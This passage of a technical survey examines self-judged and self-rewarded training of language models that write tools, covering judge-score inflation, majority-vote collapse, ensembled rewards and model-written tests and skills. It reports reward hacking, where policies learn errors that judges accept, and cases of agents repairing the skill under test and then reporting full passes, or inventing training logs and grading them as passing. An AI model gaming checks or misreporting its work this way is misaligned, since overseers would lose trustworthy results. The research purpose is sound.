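To check whether the judge was responsible, Zhou kept the same algorithm and data but rewarded exact matches with the known answer. The gap between the judge's scores and true accuracy changed by less than a point, and accuracy rose by 3 points. When the judge's verdicts were the reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points in this comparison and accuracy stayed flat. Preference training alone therefore doesn't inflate the judge's scores.

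Even a perfect reward raised accuracy by only 3 points in the short control run, so the flat accuracy under self-judging is weak evidence that a model can't learn anything from a reward it gives itself.

Inflation doesn't require training. Zhou reports that Jane Pan and colleagues had already seen it in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), where judge scores rose when one model repeatedly revised an output and judged the revisions. Zhou's own test without training is closer to tool writing. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent LiveCodeBench problems and judged them all without running them. For each problem, a selection rule then picked a program that the judge accepted, if there was one. Hidden unit tests determined whether programs were actually correct.

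With one candidate program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points above the true pass rate. With 16 candidates, the gap grew to 59 points. Some of this growth is automatic, because the judge has more chances to accept a program. More worryingly, the true pass rate of the selected programs rose only from 27% to 29%.

In a separate audit with the same model, the judge accepted 88% of correct programs and 45% of wrong ones, so it should have done better at selection than it did. It may have been distinguishing easy problems from hard ones rather than correct programs from wrong ones for the same problem, as in the experiments of Campos and colleagues. It is also possible that few problems had both correct and wrong candidates. In either case, error rates pooled across problems would have made selection look more useful than it was.

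### How far Zhou's result carries

The largest gaps come from a deliberately weakened policy. To study a policy at the limit of its ability without changing the task, Zhou switched off the model's reasoning mode and had it return only a final answer with a short trace. This held accuracy near 20% on problems the model can mostly solve. With reasoning on, starting accuracy was between 76% and 88%, and the gap was only about 9 to 13 points. The judge was told to solve the problem independently, but its whole reply was limited to 256 tokens.

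A tool-writing policy may well be in the exposed range at the start of training, since it can get most tools wrong even with full reasoning. The natural code experiment supports this, because the model reasoned freely and still got only about 30% of the programs right.

Drift also varies between runs. Zhou repeated the self-play loop with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, using five seeds. The pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs, while accuracy stayed flat, and fell slightly in the other two. A builder who ran only one seed could therefore have found inflation or missed it. In the three inflated runs, outputs also grew longer, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to between 40% and 44%. In the inflated Qwen3 runs, by contrast, accepted errors had become shorter, so output length is a useful warning only if the builder watches for changes in both directions.

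All these runs used preference pairs, lasted only a few iterations, and involved no tool writing. Still, judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors, although commit-first judging rejected nearly all of them.

### Rewards from agreement

A model can also supply its own reward without judging anything. In majority voting, the policy answers the same question several times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct. Matching attempts earn 1, and the rest earn 0. For tools, the program could run many functions the policy wrote on the same input and compare their outputs.

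Suppose the program runs ten bit-counting tools on 76,778,227, which has fourteen 1s in binary. Five of the tools check only the lowest 16 bits and return 9, four return 14, and one counts the 1s among the decimal digits and returns 0. The table gives the GRPO advantages under an exact check, under majority voting, and under a softer rule that sets each attempt's reward to the share of the group that agrees with it.

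| Returned value | Tools | Exact check | Majority vote | Share in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | −0.82 | +1.00 | +0.69 |
| 14 (correct) | 4 | +1.22 | −1.00 | −0.17 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.82 | −1.00 | −2.74 |

Majority voting penalises the correct tools as heavily as the one that returns 0. The softer rule penalises them less, but still pushes the policy towards 9. If each round of majority voting doubled the odds of returning 9, the share of tools returning 9 would rise from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97% over five rounds, and the share returning 14 would fall from 40% to about 2%.

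*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) includes a proposition about model collapse. If the reward is 1 for the most common sampled answer and 0 for every other answer, then as training maximises the reward, the probability of the answer that was most likely at the start converges to 1, even if that answer is wrong. With small groups of samples, the outcome is slightly less certain because a less likely answer will sometimes win the vote by luck. If two answers start with similar probabilities, either could prevail.

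The same argument explains why rewarding the majority answer often helps. When the most common answer is right, training makes the policy give it every time, so a single attempt becomes about as accurate as a majority vote. This training can't teach the policy an answer that it hardly ever gives.

A policy can also make its answers agree without solving anything. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem. All its attempts agree, so each earns full reward. Under GRPO, the advantages are zero when every answer in a group agrees, so the reward can't move the policy out of this state.

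Their alternative, CoVo, bases the score on the steps before the answer. The training program cuts each attempt into steps and asks the model, after each one, which of the sampled answers it now finds most likely. An attempt gets a higher reward if its steps favour its own final answer throughout, and a lower one if they favour another answer until late. On the MMLU knowledge questions, 82% of the steps in correct attempts favoured the attempt's final answer, compared with 24% in wrong attempts. The signal is strong on average, but a policy with a misconception such as the false leap-year rule would apply that rule steadily from the first step, so its wrong answers could look just as consistent as correct ones.

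On the MATH-500 benchmark, Qwen2.5-3B scored 68.2% after training with CoVo, 67.8% with majority voting and 67.4% with GRPO on known answers. These scores are practically the same, but Zhang and colleagues also report that majority voting collapses as training continues. The 67.8% presumably comes from before the collapse, in which case getting that score depends on knowing when to stop training.

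### When long runs collapse

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared a range of rewards that need no labels. Some are higher when the model's attempts agree, and others when the model is more confident, for example when it gives its own tokens a high probability. In their analysis, all of these rewards eventually sharpen the model's initial distribution, so that likely answers become more likely and unlikely ones vanish. This helps if the model's initial confidence correlates with correctness and does serious harm if it doesn't.

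In their experiments, performance rose and then fell with every method. The collapse came at different times, depending mainly on the starting model rather than on engineering choices, so better settings are unlikely to remove the problem. However, runs on small, specialised datasets avoided collapse even when the model's initial preferences were all wrong. He and colleagues therefore recommend these rewards for test-time training, where a model trains briefly on the problems it has to solve.

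They also measure how many steps a model lasts before it collapses, which they call the Model Collapse Step. This number indicates how well the model's confidence matches correctness. They report that it predicts how much the model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning, and that measuring it takes much less compute than a full run.

He et al. exclude general self-rewarding methods such as that of Yuan et al., so their results don't directly cover a judge that reads a tool and scores it. They tested self-verification, which they class as an external reward because it relies on checking being easier than solving. It kept improving without the collapse. They call this evidence preliminary, and it seems to conflict with Zhou's results. The two would be consistent if the checks in He et al.'s experiments were easy enough for the model to do reliably, whereas Zhou's judge mostly failed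 to do the arithmetic.

The invented model at the start of this section gets better and then worse in the same way, while its pass rate climbs throughout. A builder therefore can't tell from the reward alone when the model is at its best.

### The self-confirming loop

A paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 breaks the problem down further. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, describe three properties of a self-given reward that can harm training:

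- Noise is the average distance between the reward an attempt gets and the reward it deserves. In the bit-counting example, majority voting gives the wrong reward to nine of the ten tools, so the noise is 0.9. Paying by share of agreement lowers it to 0.5.
- Coupling is how closely the reward follows what the policy's own answers would imply. With majority voting by a single policy, the two are identical and coupling is at its maximum.
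- Skew is whether the errors favour paying for wrong answers or withholding reward from correct ones, compared with errors that fall at random.

To separate the three, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on synthetic arithmetic problems with known answers and corrupted the correct reward in controlled ways. More noise slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy, and above some level training collapsed. At the same noise level, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward correct ones. Coupling helped on questions where the most common answer was right and hurt where it was wrong.

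The second result suggests that a stricter cut-off for a judge is worth using if it replaces some false acceptances with an equal number of false rejections. It doesn't establish how many correct tools a builder should be willing to reject to avoid one wrong acceptance.

In real runs without labels, Tan and colleagues found that noise grew during training and shifted towards rewarding wrong answers. The evaluation is circular because the model earns reward for a confident mistake, becomes more confident in it, and then earns reward for it more often.

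The proposed remedy, RLER (reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards), trains two policies and pools the votes from their tools. Suppose the first policy writes eight bit-counting tools, of which five return 9 and three return 14, the correct answer. A vote among these tools alone would reward 9. If one of the second policy's eight tools returns 9, six return 14 and one returns 0, the pooled vote is nine to six in favour of 14, so 9 is no longer rewarded.

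The reward then blends two rules according to how confident the pooled vote is:

$$r = (1-\alpha)\,\bar p + \alpha\,m$$

Here $\bar p$ is the pooled share of attempts that gave the same answer, $m$ is 1 for the winning answer and 0 for any other, and $\alpha$ is the confidence in the winner. If $\alpha$ is the winner's share, 9/16, a tool that returns 14 earns 0.81 and one that returns 9 earns 0.16. The actual method also weights each answer by the probabilities the models gave its tokens. When confidence in the winner is low, RLER trains on fewer of the winning attempts. The two policies train on different questions, which keeps them from becoming alike, and at the end the program merges their weights into one model.

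Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and averaged its scores over six benchmarks. The last column gives the share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts.

| Reward | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Language model as judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Share in agreement | 27.1% | 31.6% |
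| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Co-rewarding, the best earlier method | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Known answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

RLER achieves about nine tenths of the gain that comes from training with known answers. Tan and colleagues report a 6.2% relative improvement over the best earlier method, which amounts to 2.2 percentage points. This improvement comes from three of the six benchmarks. On the other three, the two methods are within 2 points of each other and neither is consistently ahead.

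The last column fits the sharpening account well. With every method that used no labels, the model solved fewer problems in eight attempts after training than before, even where its average accuracy rose by a third or more. The policy became more reliable on problems it could already solve and lost some of its rarer correct answers. This loss could matter for a policy that writes tools, because a builder can often sample several tools and keep the one that passes the tests.

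The most relevant result for self-judged tools is that training on a language model's verdicts cut accuracy almost in half. Tan and colleagues class this method among those in which a model rewards itself. They found that the judge's rewards were less coupled to the policy overall but could stay closely coupled to it on wrong answers. This is a single baseline, though, and it used a model specialised in solving mathematics, which may judge poorly. The result shows that self-judging can fail badly, but it doesn't establish that it usually does.

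RLER kept improving smoothly as Tan and colleagues increased the unlabelled data from 8,000 to about a million samples. Two policies can still share a misconception, and pooling their votes then makes the wrong answer look better supported. In the example above, this would require both policies to stop at the sixteenth bit, which two models with similar training might well do.

### Self-judged runs that improved

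Simonds and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The model improved by about 20% whether its reward came from a frozen copy of itself judging the solutions or from a program verifying them. Its responses also grew longer at a similar rate in both runs.

This success depended on the wording of the judge's prompt. Simonds and colleagues tried four versions. Early in training, the judge rejected nearly every wrong solution with all four. With the three less explicit prompts, the policy later found wrong answers that the judge accepted, and the reward stopped tracking correctness. Only the most explicit prompt remained reliable to the end of training. Testing the judge before training would have shown little difference between the prompts, so a builder has to keep testing it on the policy's latest outputs.

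Two other precautions probably helped. The judge received only the text inside the answer tags, so the policy couldn't use explanations to influence its verdict, and the judge stayed fixed throughout the run. Countdown solutions are also easy to check. The first precaution can only partly apply to a judge of tools, because it must also assess the comments and the schema.

The training needed no labels, but Simonds and colleagues did need them to choose the prompt. They revised the prompt to reduce false acceptances, and they knew which versions had failed because a program was checking the same solutions. Someone without a verifier could easily have chosen one of the other three prompts.

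The results on integration are more modest. Training Qwen 2.5 7B on its own practice problems, with the model judging its own answers, raised its score on the 2025 MIT Integration Bee qualifying exam by 8 percentage points to 43%, one point above GPT-4o. The exam has 20 problems, so the gain amounts to less than two problems. In the experiment on simpler integrals, the false-positive rate rose slowly during training while accuracy continued to improve. The early rounds of the invented model show the same pattern, so the run may have stopped before any decline in accuracy.

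Simonds and colleagues got a larger gain with an outside judge. They used GPT-4o, which scored 42% on the exam, to judge a version of Qwen that had been trained on DeepSeek's reasoning and started at 50%. Qwen's score rose to 67% and was still improving when they stopped because of the cost. A judge can therefore help a policy that solves more problems than the judge does, at least where checking is easier than solving.

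Ou and colleagues tested SERL on summaries, stories and general questions. For each prompt, Qwen3-8B writes four responses and compares each pair four times, which gives 24 verdicts. A response's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. As judge, the model also receives a reward of +1 for each verdict that agrees with the overall ranking and −1 for each that contradicts it.

Two controls remove known biases. One swaps the order of the two responses in half of the comparisons. Without this, the judge came to prefer whichever response was second. The other control counts a comparison only if the winner's length is within 20% of the loser's, and sets the credit for a win to the loser's length divided by the winner's. If a 500-word response beats a 550-word one, it gets 1.1, and if the longer one wins, it gets 0.91. Without this control, summaries grew from about 600 to over 1,000 tokens within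 a few dozen steps.

AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often an outside language model prefers a system's answers to a fixed set of reference answers. Qwen3-8B's length-corrected score rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. Without the swap, the final score was 54.0%, and without the judge's own reward, it was 54.5%. The method of Yuan and colleagues, which scores each answer separately, reached only 51.3% from the same model. However, Ou and colleagues left out that method's initial supervised training to keep the comparison free of outside labels.

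These gains were measured by an outside evaluator, but it is another language model and may share the judge's biases. GPT-4o also preferred the trained model's summaries and stories to the original model's, with win rates of about 62%. Length may explain some of that preference, because the stories were 21% longer and the summaries 12% longer. The length control slowed this growth but didn't stop it.

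The best performance came within 48 training steps, which is too short to rule out a later collapse. The reward for consistent verdicts could also cause drift. A judge that always prefers the response with more headings is consistent, so this reward would strengthen that habit as readily as good judgment. In a tool-writing loop, the judge could similarly favor long comments or elaborate error handling.

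Comparing responses in pairs prevents one failure that Zhou observed, where the judge accepts everything, because every comparison has a loser. But it also makes the average reward the same for every prompt, apart from the length adjustment, however good or bad the responses are. A builder who rewards tools this way therefore can't detect drift from a rising pass rate, and has to run the tools to find out whether they are improving.

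## When the model also writes the tests or criteria

Running a tool gives a result that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of the code, but someone still has to choose the inputs and the expected answers. If the policy chooses them, the evaluation is still circular, because the same misunderstanding of the task can shape both the tool and its tests.

Suppose the policy has to write a tool that finds the real solutions of polynomial equations. The four solved examples in its prompt have degree one or two, as they do in SMITH, so it treats the task as limited to those degrees. Its tool reads the coefficients of $x^2$ and $x$ and the constant, and applies the quadratic formula. The policy then writes ten tests, such as $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$ with the solutions 2 and 3. The tool passes all ten and scores 100%.

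The equation $x^3 - 6x^2 + 11x - 6 = 0$ has the solutions 1, 2 and 3. The tool ignores the first term, computes a discriminant of $11^2 - 4 \times 6 \times 6 = -23$, and reports that there are no real solutions. SMITH's held-out questions use equations of degree three to five, so they would expose this fault.

### Why more tests may not help

A test exposes a wrong tool only if it exercises the fault and has the right expected answer. Let $m$ be the share of wrong tools whose fault comes from a misunderstanding that also shaped the tests, so that no test the policy writes will expose it. If each test has an independent chance $c$ of exposing any other fault, then the share of wrong tools that pass $n$ tests is

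$$f = m + (1-m)(1-c)^n$$

If $m$ and $c$ are both 30%, one test passes 79% of the wrong tools, a set of five passes 42%, and a set of twenty passes 30%. Adding more tests achieves almost nothing, because tests catch ordinary slips but can't bring $f$ below $m$.

Rewarding the policy for passing its own tests also encourages it to write easy ones. Suppose attempt A is the quadratic solver with its ten quadratic tests, and attempt B is a solver for any degree. B's ten tests are three quadratics and seven harder equations, and B fails two of the harder ones. A scores 100% and B scores 80%. In a group of two, GRPO gives A an advantage of +1 and B −1, so the update makes the worse tool and the weaker tests more likely.

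Running every tool on every test would reverse this result. A would pass 13 of the 20 tests (its own ten and B's three quadratics), and B would pass 18. Pooling tests only helps if the model understood the task in at least one attempt. If no attempt in a group includes tests beyond quadratics, the pooled tests will have the same gap.

The expected answers can also come from the tool itself. If a policy runs its tool and copies the output into a test, the tool will always pass that test. This can happen without deliberate cheating, for example when the policy judges the output reasonable and writes a test to match it.

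### An agent that repaired what it was testing

*AEVAL* (Anand, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case like this from a production system at NVIDIA. A developer had changed a skill, which is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent reads before it attempts a task. An agent ran the skill to check that it still worked, and the run failed because a configuration entry was missing. The agent added the entry, ran the skill again, and wrote its assertions (statements that must hold for the test to pass) after seeing the corrected output. It reported a 100% pass rate for a skill that didn't work as written.

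Anand and colleagues call this self-correction bias and describe it by comparing two quantities. For a skill $s$ and a test prompt $x$,

$$q^\star(s) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ works at the first attempt, unmodified}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad \hat q_{\text{naive}}(s) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the final state satisfies } x\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The developer wants to know $q^\star$, but an ordinary agent-run test measures $\hat q_{\text{naive}}$. The two differ whenever the agent can repair a broken skill during the run. The better the agent is at debugging, the less the developer can learn about the skill from the agent's final result.

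They blame the fact that one agent both ran and graded the skill, and that it wrote the assertions after seeing the output. In their remedy, the assertions are written before the run and are based only on the skill's instructions and an expected outcome declared by the developer. A separate grader then reads the prompt, the record of the run, the output files and the assertions, but cannot change the skill or its output. If an assertion holds only because the agent made a repair, the grader must mark it as failed.

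Anand and colleagues also forbid the agent from simulating results. Before they added this rule, agents that couldn't reach a computing cluster invented a full set of training logs and graded them as passing.

To test the remedy, they gave a skill for image segmentation the wrong names for three commands. In an ordinary agent-run test, the agent patched the names and reported a score of 100%. Under the new procedure, the grader recorded three errors and two repairs, and marked as failed the assertion that the configured names work without modification. The evidence is mostly qualitative, and they don't report the first-attempt pass rate for this case or how often the grader misses a repair.

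The procedure prevents repairs from counting, but the separate grader is also a language model and can still share the tool-writing model's misunderstandings. If the grader wrote its assertions from the quadratic solver's own description, it would test only quadratics, and a cubic could come only from the developer's expected outcome. Anand and colleagues use a generic test for skills without a declared outcome, and that test lacks this outside information.

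A tool-writing loop can prevent this kind of repair more simply. SMITH's evaluator can't repair the code because it never sees it. Where an agent has access to the files, a builder can make them read-only during the test, as Anand and colleagues also suggest.

### What self-written skills are worth

The size of the problem depends on how often a model's unaided work is wrong. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this for skills, using 87 tasks from fields such as finance, engineering and natural science. Each task comes with instructions, data, a curated skill and a fixed set of tests that the agent doesn't see. An agent attempts each task three times with the skill and three times without it.

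Li and colleagues also tested three combinations of agent and model with skills that the model wrote for itself. In one session, the agent read the task and wrote a skill without solving it. In a second session, a fresh agent attempted the task with only that skill. The self-written column below comes from the differences they report.

| Agent and model | No skill | Self-written skill | Curated skill |
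|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

On *SkillsBench*, self-written skills lowered the pass rate by 8 to 12 points. *SoK*, a survey of agent skills (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), cites the often-quoted loss of 1.3 points from the benchmark's first version, which had 86 tasks and seven combinations of agent and model. The tasks and models have changed since, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that models have become worse at writing skills.

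When Li and colleagues read the records, they found several reasons for the loss. Some skills contained confident but wrong instructions, the second agent never opened others, and in some runs writing the skill displaced work on the task. A tool loop that gives the schema directly to the evaluator avoids the last two problems, so the figures don't establish how often self-written tools would be wrong.

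Tests commonly measure only whether an agent succeeds when using a skill, which can lead to successes being wrongly attributed to the skill. An agent using GPT-5.5 and its own skills passed 35.5% of the time, but the same agent did better without them. The same mistake can happen with an evaluator that solves some questions unaided.

Subtracting the evaluator's accuracy without a tool corrects for this. But if every tool in a GRPO group is tested on the same questions, the subtraction cancels out because it lowers every score by the same amount. The subtraction does matter when a program decides whether to admit a tool to a library, and when each attempt includes its own tests.

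### Criteria taken from the skill itself

In *SKILLAXE*, Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2026) tried to improve self-written skills without outside tests. Their system runs the agent with and without the skill, and a judge compares the two results. A model also turns the skill's instructions into a list of rules and scores the agent's output against them. The system measures how well the skill's description identifies the right tasks and how many possible approaches the skill supports. A model then uses these findings to rewrite the skill.

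For each relevant rule $i$, a judge estimates how well the agent followed it ($a_i$), how precise the rule is ($g_i$), and how much of any failure is the skill's fault ($f_i$), all between 0 and 1. With a weight $w_i$ for the rule's importance, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, g_i\, c_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad c_i = a_i + (1-a_i)(1-f_i)$$

This distinguishes a bad rule from an agent's failure to follow a rule. If a rule specifies yellow with the exact code FFFF00 and the agent uses another shade, $f_i$ is 0 and the rule keeps full credit. If the rule specifies only "yellow", the skill is partly at fault, and the rewriting step adds the code.

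But the formula has no term for whether a rule is correct. Suppose a skill says to apply the quadratic formula to the last three coefficients of any polynomial. The rule is precise, so if the agent follows it, $g_i$ and $a_i$ are both 1 and the rule gets a perfect score. Only the comparison with the run that had no skill could reveal the mistake. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that their rule-level checks can't detect a skill that is consistent but teaches the wrong strategy.

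They tested one round of rewriting on 77 *SkillsBench* tasks, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent.

| Skill | Pass rate, benchmark's tests | Pass rate, model as judge | Mean reward, benchmark's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 42.7% | 24.9% |
| Self-written | 32.5% | 39.0% | 25.8% |
| Self-written and refined | 41.6% | 54.5% | 27.3% |
| Human-written | 51.9% | 62.3% | 46.0% |

Refining closes 47% of the gap between self-written and human-written skills by the first measure and 67% by the second. By mean reward, it closes only 7%. That gain of 1.5 points is much smaller than the margins of error, which are 8 to 10 points.

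The first and third columns use the same tests, so they should agree more closely. If a pass required full marks on a run, the pass rate could never exceed the mean reward. The pass rate must therefore include partial successes, or tasks that the agent passed in only one of its two runs. Among the eight tasks that improved most, five started from a reward of zero, and none of those five rose above 0.33. Refining seems mainly to have helped the agent produce some output where it had produced none, as Gautam and colleagues also conclude, but it's much less clear that the output was right.

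A second experiment gave an Excel assistant libraries of skills written from 200 training tasks. On 50 new spreadsheet tasks, it passed 16% without skills and 52% with either the refined or the unrefined library. Refining reduced the library from 69 skills to 22 but didn't improve accuracy. The higher pass rate suggests that self-written skills can be very useful, in contrast to the *SkillsBench* results. But the assistant opened a skill from the unrefined library in only 20% of its queries. So little use can't easily explain a 36-point gain, unless the list of skill names helped by itself or the runs differed in some other way.

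### Testing the criteria before using them

A model-written test can be wrong, so a builder can test it before relying on it. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) does this for office tasks that have no fixed answer, such as writing a weekly report from a spreadsheet. Three model "jurors" draft the requirements from the task, then revise them after seeing a few attempts. Another model turns each requirement into a check that can be rerun later. One check might recompute a completion rate from the source rows and report 78% expected but 92% found.

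The system then tests its own checks with labelled cases. Control cases meet the requirement, error cases clearly break it, and boundary cases narrowly fail it. For the polynomial tool, a first draft of the check might test whether each returned solution makes the polynomial zero. This check accepts 1, 2 and 3 for the cubic above (a control case) and rejects 4 (an error case), but it wrongly accepts a tool that returns only 1 and 2 (a boundary case). A repaired check would also count the real solutions.

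The system accepts a repair only under strict conditions. Let $G$ be the set of cases that the old checks judged correctly, $F$ the newly found failures, $\tilde G$ the cases that the repaired checks judge correctly, and $\tilde U$ the cases they leave undecided. The repair must satisfy

$$G \subseteq \tilde G, \qquad F \cap \tilde G \neq \varnothing, \qquad \tilde U = \varnothing$$

It must keep every previously correct case correct, fix at least one failure, and leave no case undecided. When the attacks expose no more failures or the budget runs out, the checks freeze. The agent then revises its work against them, and they can change again only between rounds.

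Under these conditions, the checks never lose a case they have once judged correctly. However, the labels also come from language models, and Feng, Qi and colleagues didn't measure how accurate the labels are. If the labelling models also took the task to cover only quadratics, they might label "no real solutions" as an acceptable answer to a cubic. The conditions would then preserve that mistake just as they preserve correct labels.

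The system's evaluation used 50 tasks from WorkBuddy Bench Office and 104 from Claw-Eval, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the agent. The "all three" columns give the share of tasks the agent passed in all three runs.

| Output delivered | WorkBuddy, mean score | WorkBuddy, all three | Claw-Eval, mean score | Claw-Eval, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 81.1 | 45.0% | 89.4 | 78.4% |
| Always the version revised against the checks | 81.1 | 56.0% | 91.0 | 87.5% |
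| Chosen from three candidates using the checks | 82.2 | 54.0% | 91.5 | 83.7% |

Revising against frozen checks made the agent more consistent on both benchmarks, by 11 and 9 points, with 95% intervals that exclude zero. The case for using the checks to choose among candidates is weaker. Choosing gave slightly higher mean scores than always delivering the revision, but the intervals for these differences include zero, and choosing was less consistent. The system also makes many more model calls than the agent alone, and there is no comparison at equal compute.

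The checks agreed with the benchmarks' graders about which of two candidates was better in 82.3% of pairs on WorkBuddy and 80.5% on Claw-Eval, counting ties as agreement. The Claw-Eval grader and the agent both used DeepSeek V4 Flash, so that evaluation is still partly circular. The WorkBuddy figures are better evidence because fixed rules determine 70% to 95% of each score.

Feng, Qi and colleagues didn't use the checks as a reward in reinforcement learning. If the checks were frozen, a score couldn't rise because the standard had changed, but a policy trained against them for long enough can learn which faults they miss, as the invented model in the previous section did. Changing the checks more often makes scores harder to compare. EvoRubrics (2026) reportedly rewrites its criteria at every training step, so two scores from different steps don't measure the same thing. Updating between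 rounds is a reasonable compromise, provided the builder rescores some old tools after each update to see how far the standard has moved.

### Comparing runs with and without the skill

*SELFEVOSKILL* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) relies less on written criteria. The system starts from an existing skill and runs the same agent on a task twice, with and without the skill. A model compares the two runs, looks for the passages in the skill that might explain the differences, and edits them. The system repeats this up to five times and restores an earlier version if a later comparison suggests that an edit did harm.

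As a second safeguard, the system turns explicit requirements in the task's text, such as file names, column headings and values it can recompute, into fixed checks before any editing. It writes these checks without looking at the skill or the runs, so a mistake in the skill can't influence them. An edit that breaks one of these checks fails, regardless of the model's judgment.

On 89 *SkillsBench* tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 earned a mean reward of 40.9% without a skill, 56.7% with the curated skills and 73.9% with the revised skills. The revision process received neither the benchmark's tests nor its rewards. This result is the strongest evidence here that a model can improve a skill without external scores.

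The gain may be overstated, because every figure uses the better of two attempts at each task. If an attempt succeeds half the time at random, the better of two succeeds 75% of the time, while a skill that always or never works gains nothing from a second attempt. This scoring may favour the revised skills, which vary more than the others because each attempt uses a separately revised skill. Gao and colleagues also evaluate each skill on the same task the system revised it for, so a skill could contain what the agent worked out during up to ten earlier runs and be of little use for the next task. The result doesn't carry over directly to tools, which have to answer questions that the policy hasn't seen.

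They tested the pairing by giving another version of the system two runs with the skill, instead of one with and one without. Using GLM-5.2, the paired version scored 64.0% and the other 59.4%, a difference of about four tasks out of 89. They give no margin of error. One pair of runs is also a noisy comparison. If the agent succeeds half the time whether or not it has the skill, the two runs will have different outcomes by chance in half of all pairs. Repeating the comparison probably helps. Limiting the system to a single round lowered its reward from 73.0% to 64.0%.

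The fixed checks cover file names and headings, so a skill can pass them even if the plan in the file wouldn't work. A task about running a power grid gives an example. In the version without the comparison run, the model attributed a failure to the skill and rewrote the skill. The new skill passed every structural check but earned a reward of zero from the benchmark.

Scores from different papers on this benchmark aren't directly comparable. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) found that only 79 of its 87 tasks were among the 86 in an earlier study, and that some of those 79 had changed. Gao and colleagues list their score of 73.9% beside 71.1% and 51.2% for two systems that did use outside marks, but note that the models and procedures also differed.

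These methods protect against different errors. The last column of the table asks what it would take for each to catch the quadratic solver.

| Method | What stays fixed | What a model still decides | What would expose the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anand and colleagues | Assertions written before the run | The assertions and the grades | A declared outcome that mentions higher degrees |
| Gautam and colleagues | The task | The rules and all the scores | A cubic in the task, and a judge that notices the wrong answer |
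| Feng, Qi and colleagues | Checks, for one round | The requirements, the checks and the labels | A cubic among the attack cases, with the right label |
| Gao and colleagues | Checks from the task's text | The comparison of runs and the edits | A cubic in the task, and a better run without the tool |

In every row, the information that exposes the solver's mistake comes from the task, a person, or a model that hasn't made the same one. A better procedure makes a cubic more likely to count once it appears, but doesn't guarantee that one will appear.

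### Standards that are too strict

Model-written and human-written standards can both be too strict and reject good work. One skill that Gao and colleagues revised, for removing names from documents, stopped unless more than 80% of the text remained. Its checking code required at least 70%, but the task asked for only 60%, so the skill rejected valid work. The system corrected this by lowering both limits to 60%, and the reward on that task then rose from 0 to 1.

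Strictness also depends on which model applies the standard. Anand and colleagues ran one workflow six times, three times with an agent based on a Claude model and three times with one based on a GPT model. Both agents found much the same faults, but the Claude-based agent rated 41% of its suggested fixes serious enough to block a release, while the GPT-based agent rated 82% of its fixes that serious. The agents wrote a separate list of 10 to 18 assertions in each run, so the pass rates, which ranged from 70% to 89%, were not measured against a common standard.

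Gautam and colleagues argue that the benchmark's own tests are too strict, because they require details that the task doesn't specify. When the agent had no skill and produced some output, those tests passed 57% of the tasks and a model judge passed 91%. Someone would have to inspect the outputs on which the judge and the tests disagree to find out whether the judge is fairer or too lenient.

In a tool loop, correct tools fail any test that has a wrong expected answer. If a policy writes a test saying that $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$ has the solutions −2 and −3, every correct solver fails it. In a pool of shared tests, one such error lowers every correct tool's score and raises the relative score of any tool with the matching sign error. A rising rejection rate may therefore come from wrong tests rather than a higher standard.

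### Measuring shared errors in tools

A builder can measure model-written tests the same way as a judge. The sample of 520 tools from the section on testing a judge contains 104 correct tools and 416 wrong tools, according to outside questions. The policy writes tests for each tool, and a program runs them. The builder then calculates the tests' true-positive and false-positive rates from the results.

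Next, the policy writes more tests for the wrong tools that passed. If 42% of the wrong tools pass five tests and 30% pass twenty, most of the remaining passes probably come from misunderstandings that affect all the tests, and 30% is a rough estimate of $m$. If the rate keeps falling as the policy adds tests, the first set was too small.

A second model can then write tests for the same tools from the task description alone. Suppose the policy's tests pass 125 of the 416 wrong tools, and the second model's tests expose 80 of those 125. The policy misses those 80 faults both in writing and in testing, but another model catches them. The other 45 may come from a mistake that both models make, or from an ambiguous task description. A person should read these 45 first, because clearer wording or one harder example may remove the problem for every later tool.

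The policy should write its tests before it writes the tool, or in a separate session that can't see the code. This prevents it from copying the tool's output into the tests, but it won't correct a misreading of the task. The builder should also run the tests on a few deliberately broken tools. If a solver with a reversed sign passes the tests, they are too weak to supply a reward, even if every tool the policy has written so far passes them too.

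## Choosing a judge and making its verdict independent

If the policy leaves cubics out of its tests because of a misunderstanding, a judge with the same misunderstanding may not notice that the tool fails on them. A builder therefore wants a judge whose mistakes differ from the policy's. The builder can choose a different model as the judge, or have the judge work out its own answer before it uses the policy's.

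The table lists the usual choices of judge, from most to least closely related to the policy. The compute needed for a verdict grows roughly in proportion to the judge's size.

| Judge | Extra cost | Errors it probably shares with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Live policy | No extra weights | All of them, including any that training adds |
| Frozen copy | A second set of weights in memory | Those the policy had at the start |
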